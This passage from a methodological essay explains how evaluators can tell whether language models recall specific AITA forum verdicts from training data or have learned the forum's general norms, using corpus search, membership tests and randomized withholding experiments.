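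| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.014 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.018 | +0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.022 | 0.000 |

For five of the six models, prominent questions were easier than obscure ones before the cut-off and harder after it. Li, Li and Cong conclude that these five models remembered the outcomes of prominent events, and that the sixth, Qwen2.5 7B, was too weak to do so.

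One reason to doubt this is that Qwen2.5 32B shows the reversal, even though the paper puts the model's training cut-off at October 2023 and treats both sets of questions as new to it. If that is right, memory can't have caused the reversal in this model. But the records go back to 2021, so some of the earlier questions could have been settled before the cut-off and may not have been new to the model.

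Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a stated cut-off of January 2026, so its training data could have covered 480 of the questions that were too recent for Sonnet 4.5. Remembering those outcomes should have given it an advantage over Sonnet 4.5 on the later questions, but it did no better.

The differences are also small. The paper gives no margins of error for them, but its margins for the overall scores imply that only Sonnet 4.5's reversal is larger than chance would easily produce, and only slightly. The models all answered the same questions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The result justifies looking for recall among prominent items even when the average shows no sign of it, but it is only modest evidence that Li, Li and Cong found recall there.

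### Exact vote splits

A model can match a verdict by luck, since there are only five to choose from. Guessing what percentage of the commenters who gave a verdict found the poster at fault, such as 43 percent, is much harder. An evaluator can ask the model to estimate that percentage and check how often it is almost exactly right.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) relied on the same idea. A survey in 125 countries had asked people how many of their compatriots would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. Four language models estimated the average answer in each country from facts such as its wealth, its religiosity and how many people said they would give the money themselves. The best, Claude 3.5 Haiku, missed by an average of about 5 percentage points, roughly the same as a statistical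 model fitted to the survey. Powdthavee and Geiger argue that a model that had memorized the results would have been nearly exact.

The researchers also changed the information. When they left out people's own willingness to give, the average error rose by 1.5 points for Claude and 2.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. Attaching the wrong country's name to the facts changed it by less than 1 point. The models therefore appeared to be using the facts rather than figures memorized for each country. This explanation fits less well with what happened when the researchers swapped high and low willingness, because Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. A model that depended on this fact should have made much larger errors.

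GPT-4o mini is a useful check because its stated cut-off is October 2023 and the survey results came out in February 2024. Given only the countries' names, it missed by 9.0 points, compared with 7.6 for Claude and 8.1 for Llama. Models can evidently achieve most of this accuracy without having seen the survey, though Powdthavee and Geiger accept that they can't fully rule out retrieval.

A model with an average error of 5 points could still have memorized the exact figures for a few countries. If its errors follow a bell curve, about 13 percent of its estimates, or 16 of the 125 countries, will fall within 1 point of the truth. A count clearly above 16 would suggest memorization. The best single models in Russo and colleagues' study missed by 25 points on average with AITA dilemmas, and only about 2.5 percent of estimates with that average error would fall within 1 point. Exact matches are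 therefore stronger evidence of memorization when a model's other estimates are poor.

On AITA, the evaluator should compare the rate of near-exact estimates on old and new threads, excluding lopsided threads, where guessing 95 percent NTA is often nearly right. Failing this test is only weak evidence that a model doesn't remember the material. The survey's national figures appeared only in a chart and on an interactive website, which text-trained models may never have processed, and an AITA vote split is often not written down anywhere. A model could remember a thread's verdict and several comments without having processed the tally.

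### Details that only the comments contain

Posters often add facts when commenters question them. If an evaluator shows a model only the original post and asks what other facts emerged in the thread, a model that remembers the thread might say that the poster's sister had already paid for the babysitting. The post doesn't mention the payment, so the model either guessed it or got it from the comments or a retelling.

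Guesses can be very good because AITA quarrels follow familiar patterns. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar problem in a public dataset for testing whether models reproduce their training data. Each passage appeared only once in that data, yet about 40 percent of the passages they examined were predictable enough for a model to produce without remembering the source. Their comparison with unrelated openings also works for comment details. "She had paid in advance" might be plausible after many babysitting posts, but a payment of $340 in gift cards should be likely after only one of them.

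A model that supplies such a detail has almost certainly trained on the thread or a copy, but it may not have retained the verdict. *Hubble* found that a model can memorize one fact from a document but not another. The details are therefore best used in the regression as a measure of exposure. If the model matches unexpected verdicts mainly on threads whose comments it can describe, it is probably recalling the verdicts. If it describes the comments but still answers NTA where the forum answered YTA, it remembers part of the thread, but that memory isn't raising its agreement score.

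## Using models whose training data can be searched or altered

Counting a thread's copies on the web, or asking a model what the commenters said, gives only an estimate of the model's exposure to the thread. If the developer has published the model's training text, an evaluator can search it for the thread. An evaluator who can afford to train a model can also choose which threads it trains on.

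### Finding a thread in trillions of words

Training corpora are far too large to read through for every query, so *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that sorts the text in advance. The engine treats the corpus as one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows, producing a list called a suffix array. All the occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other in this list, as words with the same first letters do in a dictionary. The engine finds them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. If the phrase doesn't occur, the search ends where it would have been, and the neighbouring entries show how much of the beginning of the phrase does occur.

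*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this engine to trace the answers of the Allen Institute's OLMo models to their training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training, finds the longest word sequences in an answer that also occur there, keeps the rarest and shows up to ten source documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace starts from the model's output, which is awkward for AITA because "YTA" occurs in a huge number of documents. An evaluator should search for the post instead. For the thread about the flatmate's bicycle, they would look up a dozen distinctive phrases from different parts of the story, open the matching documents and note whether each contains the post, the comments or the verdict. The evaluator can then sort threads into those the model saw with a verdict, those it saw without one and those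 with no match. For the regression, these groups measure exposure better than the date of the post does.

The search has to cover the text the model actually trained on. The developers of Olmo 3, the institute's 2025 models, published a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion they drew from it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mix repeats the best-rated web pages up to seven times, so a thread that appears once in the pool could appear seven times in training, or not at all. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) says that the developers of the older OLMo 2 models drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from one collection for the middle stage of training, so a document in the collection may be missing from a particular model's sample.

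### What open corpora contain of Reddit

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus that the Allen Institute used to train the first OLMo models. That corpus has a large Reddit section, but its successor, Dolma 3, has no separate Reddit source in its main pretraining mix.

| | Dolma | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit text | 378 million posts and comments | Whatever the web crawl contains, plus quiz questions based on academic subreddits |
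| Latest date | March 2023 | December 2024 for web pages |
| Form | Each post and each comment is a separate document | Web pages and rewritten questions |
| Post and verdict together? | Only if one document happens to contain both | Possible on a crawled page or a copy |

Dolma stores Reddit posts and comments as separate documents, which matters a great deal for thread recall. Soldaini and colleagues tried joining them into whole threads, but small models trained on separate documents did better on their tests. A model trained on Dolma's Reddit section could therefore process the bicycle post and its top comment at different points in training, connected only by the details that the comment repeats. It could memorize the post word for word without learning how the forum ruled.

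Some verdicts are missing from the data. Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than three votes. This would remove a short verdict such as "YTA, it wasn't your bike" but could keep a long explanation of why the poster was wrong. They also filtered for hateful and obscene language, which may have removed some sentences containing the word "asshole". And they excluded 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits, including any where more than 10 percent of posts carried an adult-content tag. The list is public, so an evaluator should first check whether AITA is on it.

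A post can reveal the verdict if the poster added an edit admitting fault. Dolma also contains web pages, and a page that reproduces a whole thread would contain both the story and the verdict.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from academic subreddits into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9 percent of the data for the middle stage of training. AITA is unlikely to count as academic, so the web crawl is a more plausible source of its threads. The developers cut the crawl from 38.7 to 9.7 billion documents by removing duplicates. Counting a thread's copies on the live web could therefore greatly overestimate how many the model trained on.

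### What an exact search misses

A search for exact wording fails when someone has retold the story, and even small changes can be enough. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in code snippets and using OLMoTrace to look for the originals. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below that of a rival method, because each new name broke up the matching sequence. Changing "flatmate" to "roommate" throughout an AITA post would break up matches in the same way.

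Such rewordings are common in training data and can affect scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data, even though its developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on reworded questions raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, by up to 22 points, but did not raise scores on a comparison test. Accuracy also rose on MuSR questions that the model had not trained on in any form, so part of the benefit came from learning what the test was like, which on AITA would count as learning the forum's norms.

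An evaluator should therefore follow the exact search with a search by sentence embeddings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends using a specially trained model, rather than a fixed similarity threshold, to decide which results tell the same story. A thread with no exact match may not be new to the model, but it probably is if the embedding search finds no match either.

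### Completion and membership tests

When the training text is secret, evaluators sometimes try to detect a post from the model's behaviour. They can ask the model to complete the post, or use a membership-inference test, which estimates from the model's probabilities for a text whether it trained on that text. Both work well only for text that the model saw many times. In *Hubble*, four membership tests on the largest model had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58 for texts inserted once, barely better than guessing, and 0.72 to 0.94 for texts inserted 16 times. Completion was even less sensitive. On one set of passages, the probabilities showed signs of memory after 4 copies, but the model reproduced the wording only after 16. Another method, which takes much more computation, compares the model with reference models trained on different samples of the data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership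 inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested it on a small model with up to 256 reference models, and the AUROC never reached 0.7. Even reliably detecting an AITA post would not show that the model had used the verdict, which may not have been in the training data.

### Withholding threads at random

Searching shows which threads a model saw, but those threads differ from the others. Dolma's filters favour long posts and well-liked comments, for example, and popular stories have more copies. Random assignment removes these differences, apart from chance. The evaluator would

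1. choose several thousand test threads and group each with its copies, retellings and follow-up posts,
2. randomly assign half of the groups to be included in training and half to be withheld,
3. leave the rest of the forum in the training data for both halves,
4. train the model, and
5. compare its agreement on the two halves.

The included threads give A2 and the withheld ones give A1, so the gap measures thread recall. Changing norms, thread popularity and story difficulty can't explain the gap, because they affect both halves equally. Withholding the threads should hardly affect what the model learns about the forum in general, since removing 8,000 threads from a dataset the size of Yudkin and colleagues' would leave 98 percent of it.

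A single model is enough to measure recall. Adding a model trained without any AITA text gives A0, and therefore the other two parts of the agreement score. That model should get the same amount of other text in place of the forum's, so that the two differ in content and not in the length of training. A further model, trained on the half that the first one didn't see, makes the recall estimate more precise. Here is what an evaluator might find:

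| | Half 1 | Half 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, trained on half 1 | 73% | 70% | |
| Model Y, trained on half 2 | 70% | 71% | |
| Model Z, trained without the forum | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Agreement when X or Y had trained on the thread | 73% | 71% | 72% |
| Agreement when X or Y had not | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Learned norms contribute 9 points (70 − 61) and thread recall contributes 2 (72 − 70). Model X's slight overall advantage over Y doesn't bias the estimate, because each model serves once as the one that saw the threads and once as the one that didn't.

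With one model, detecting a 2-point gap at 70 percent agreement takes about 16,500 threads, split between the halves. With two, every thread is compared with itself, and the total number needed is

N = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where r is the correlation between the two models' hits and the other symbols are the same as in the formula for the cut-off comparison. If r is 0.5, N is about 4,100. AITA threads are plentiful and training runs are expensive, so one model with more threads is usually the better bargain. The second model is more useful for unexpected verdicts, which are scarce. If agreement on those is 20 percent, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 2,000 of them with one model and 500 with two.

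The evaluator also has to choose how to format the threads for training. If each post and comment is a separate document, as in Dolma, the experiment may find no recall, but that would be little evidence about a model trained on complete web pages. A better design inserts some of the included threads as posts alone and others with their comments and verdict. If only the second group shows higher agreement, the model is using the verdict. If both do, familiarity with the story is enough to raise agreement.

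### Full pretraining or continued training

Full pretraining most closely matches how a commercial model learns from the forum, but it is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, and the experiment might need three such runs. Most research groups would have to use models of about 1 billion parameters, which may judge long stories badly. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to share the cost by running many experiments in a single pretraining run. The withheld threads would suit this approach because they make up a tiny part of the data.

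Continued training takes less compute than training a model from scratch. The evaluator takes a partly trained model, adds the chosen threads to its next batches of text and trains it a little longer. The evaluator must first make sure the withheld threads aren't already in the model's training data, either by searching that data or by using threads posted after it ends.

This shortcut can exaggerate recall, because the model has just seen the threads. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on OLMo-7B in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They inserted the questions from four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained copy, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then continued with ordinary text for 13 percent of the remaining training, and the gain shrank by 87 percent, to about 2 points. An evaluator who tested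 the model right after inserting AITA threads could overestimate recall several times over. Measuring the gap repeatedly as ordinary training continues would show whether it levels off or disappears.

Fine-tuning on the threads resembles pretraining even less closely. The threads come last and make up most of the data, the model often sees them several times, and each example usually has the same format as the test, a post followed by a verdict. *Hubble* shows that format can matter. It inserted WinoGrande questions into the training data in one format and tested them in another, and the models did worse on those questions than on ones they had never seen. A verdict learned from a conversation among commenters might likewise be hard to retrieve with an instruction to choose among five labels, and fine-tuning on that same instruction would hide the difficulty.

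### What controlled studies have found

No published experiment seems to have randomly withheld AITA threads from a model's training. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately added test questions to training data.

In an early study of this kind, *Data Contamination* (2022), Magar and Schwartz put labelled examples into the pretraining text of models that learn by filling in hidden words, then compared how the models did on examples they had seen and examples they hadn't. They defined memorization as how much better a model filled in the hidden labels of seen examples, and exploitation as how much better it did the actual task on those examples. Models could memorize labels without exploiting them, and both measures were affected by the learning rate and the position of the examples in the training data. These models were of an older type than today's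 chatbots, but the distinction applies directly to AITA. A model might complete an archived thread with "YTA" and still answer NTA when a user asks for its opinion, so an evaluator should test both.

To study how much repetition a model needs, Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that included questions from seven benchmarks. They inserted some groups of questions 4 to 144 times and held back 10,000 questions. The table shows the results for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount.

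| Parameters | Accuracy on withheld questions | Accuracy on questions inserted 4 times | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 5.9 points |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 11.0 points |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 15.6 points |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 15.6 points |

Four copies were enough for a large effect, but more training on other text removed it. When the smallest model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of text, even 12 copies made no detectable difference. Many current models train well beyond the Chinchilla amount, which suggests that a thread appearing once or twice in their training data usually adds little to their agreement. However, larger models memorize more easily, and Bordt and colleagues trained nothing above 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They also caution that distinctive text may be harder to forget than benchmark questions.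 AITA posts are long and full of unusual details, so this could well apply to them.

How well a model remembers a text also depends on when it sees the text during training. *Hubble* includes models that saw the inserted texts only during one quarter of training. Texts from the first quarter left no measurable memory in the final model, while texts from the last quarter left more than the same texts spread over the whole run. *Train Once, Answer All* also found that models forget inserted answers, though the effect of 144 copies was still detectable after a long stretch of further training. The smallest number of copies also had a detectable effect, but the numbers in between did not, which may be due to chance. A model that sees Reddit threads near the end of training could therefore recall much more of them than one that sees the same threads at the beginning.

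Models suitable for studying the contribution of learned norms already exist. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 versions of the training data. One version is Dolma 1.7, an updated edition of the Dolma corpus, and another is Dolma 1.7 without its Reddit section. They released three separately trained copies of the largest model for each version, but tested them on general benchmarks and not on AITA.

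An evaluator could ask both sets of models to judge the same threads. The largest models trained on 100 billion tokens from a corpus of 2.3 trillion, so if the sample was representative, any given document had about a 4 percent chance of being in it. Most of the difference in agreement between the two sets would therefore come from Reddit's general influence, and very little from recall of the test threads. This difference is a rough estimate of A1 − A0, because the second version lacks the whole Reddit section, not just AITA, and its web pages may still contain some AITA threads.

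With models this small, comparing the probabilities they assign to "YTA" and "NTA" would probably work better than counting their answers. Magnusson and colleagues found that probabilities were at least as informative as accuracy in small models. Accuracy varied by up to 2 points between copies trained on the same data, so with three copies of each, a difference of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance.
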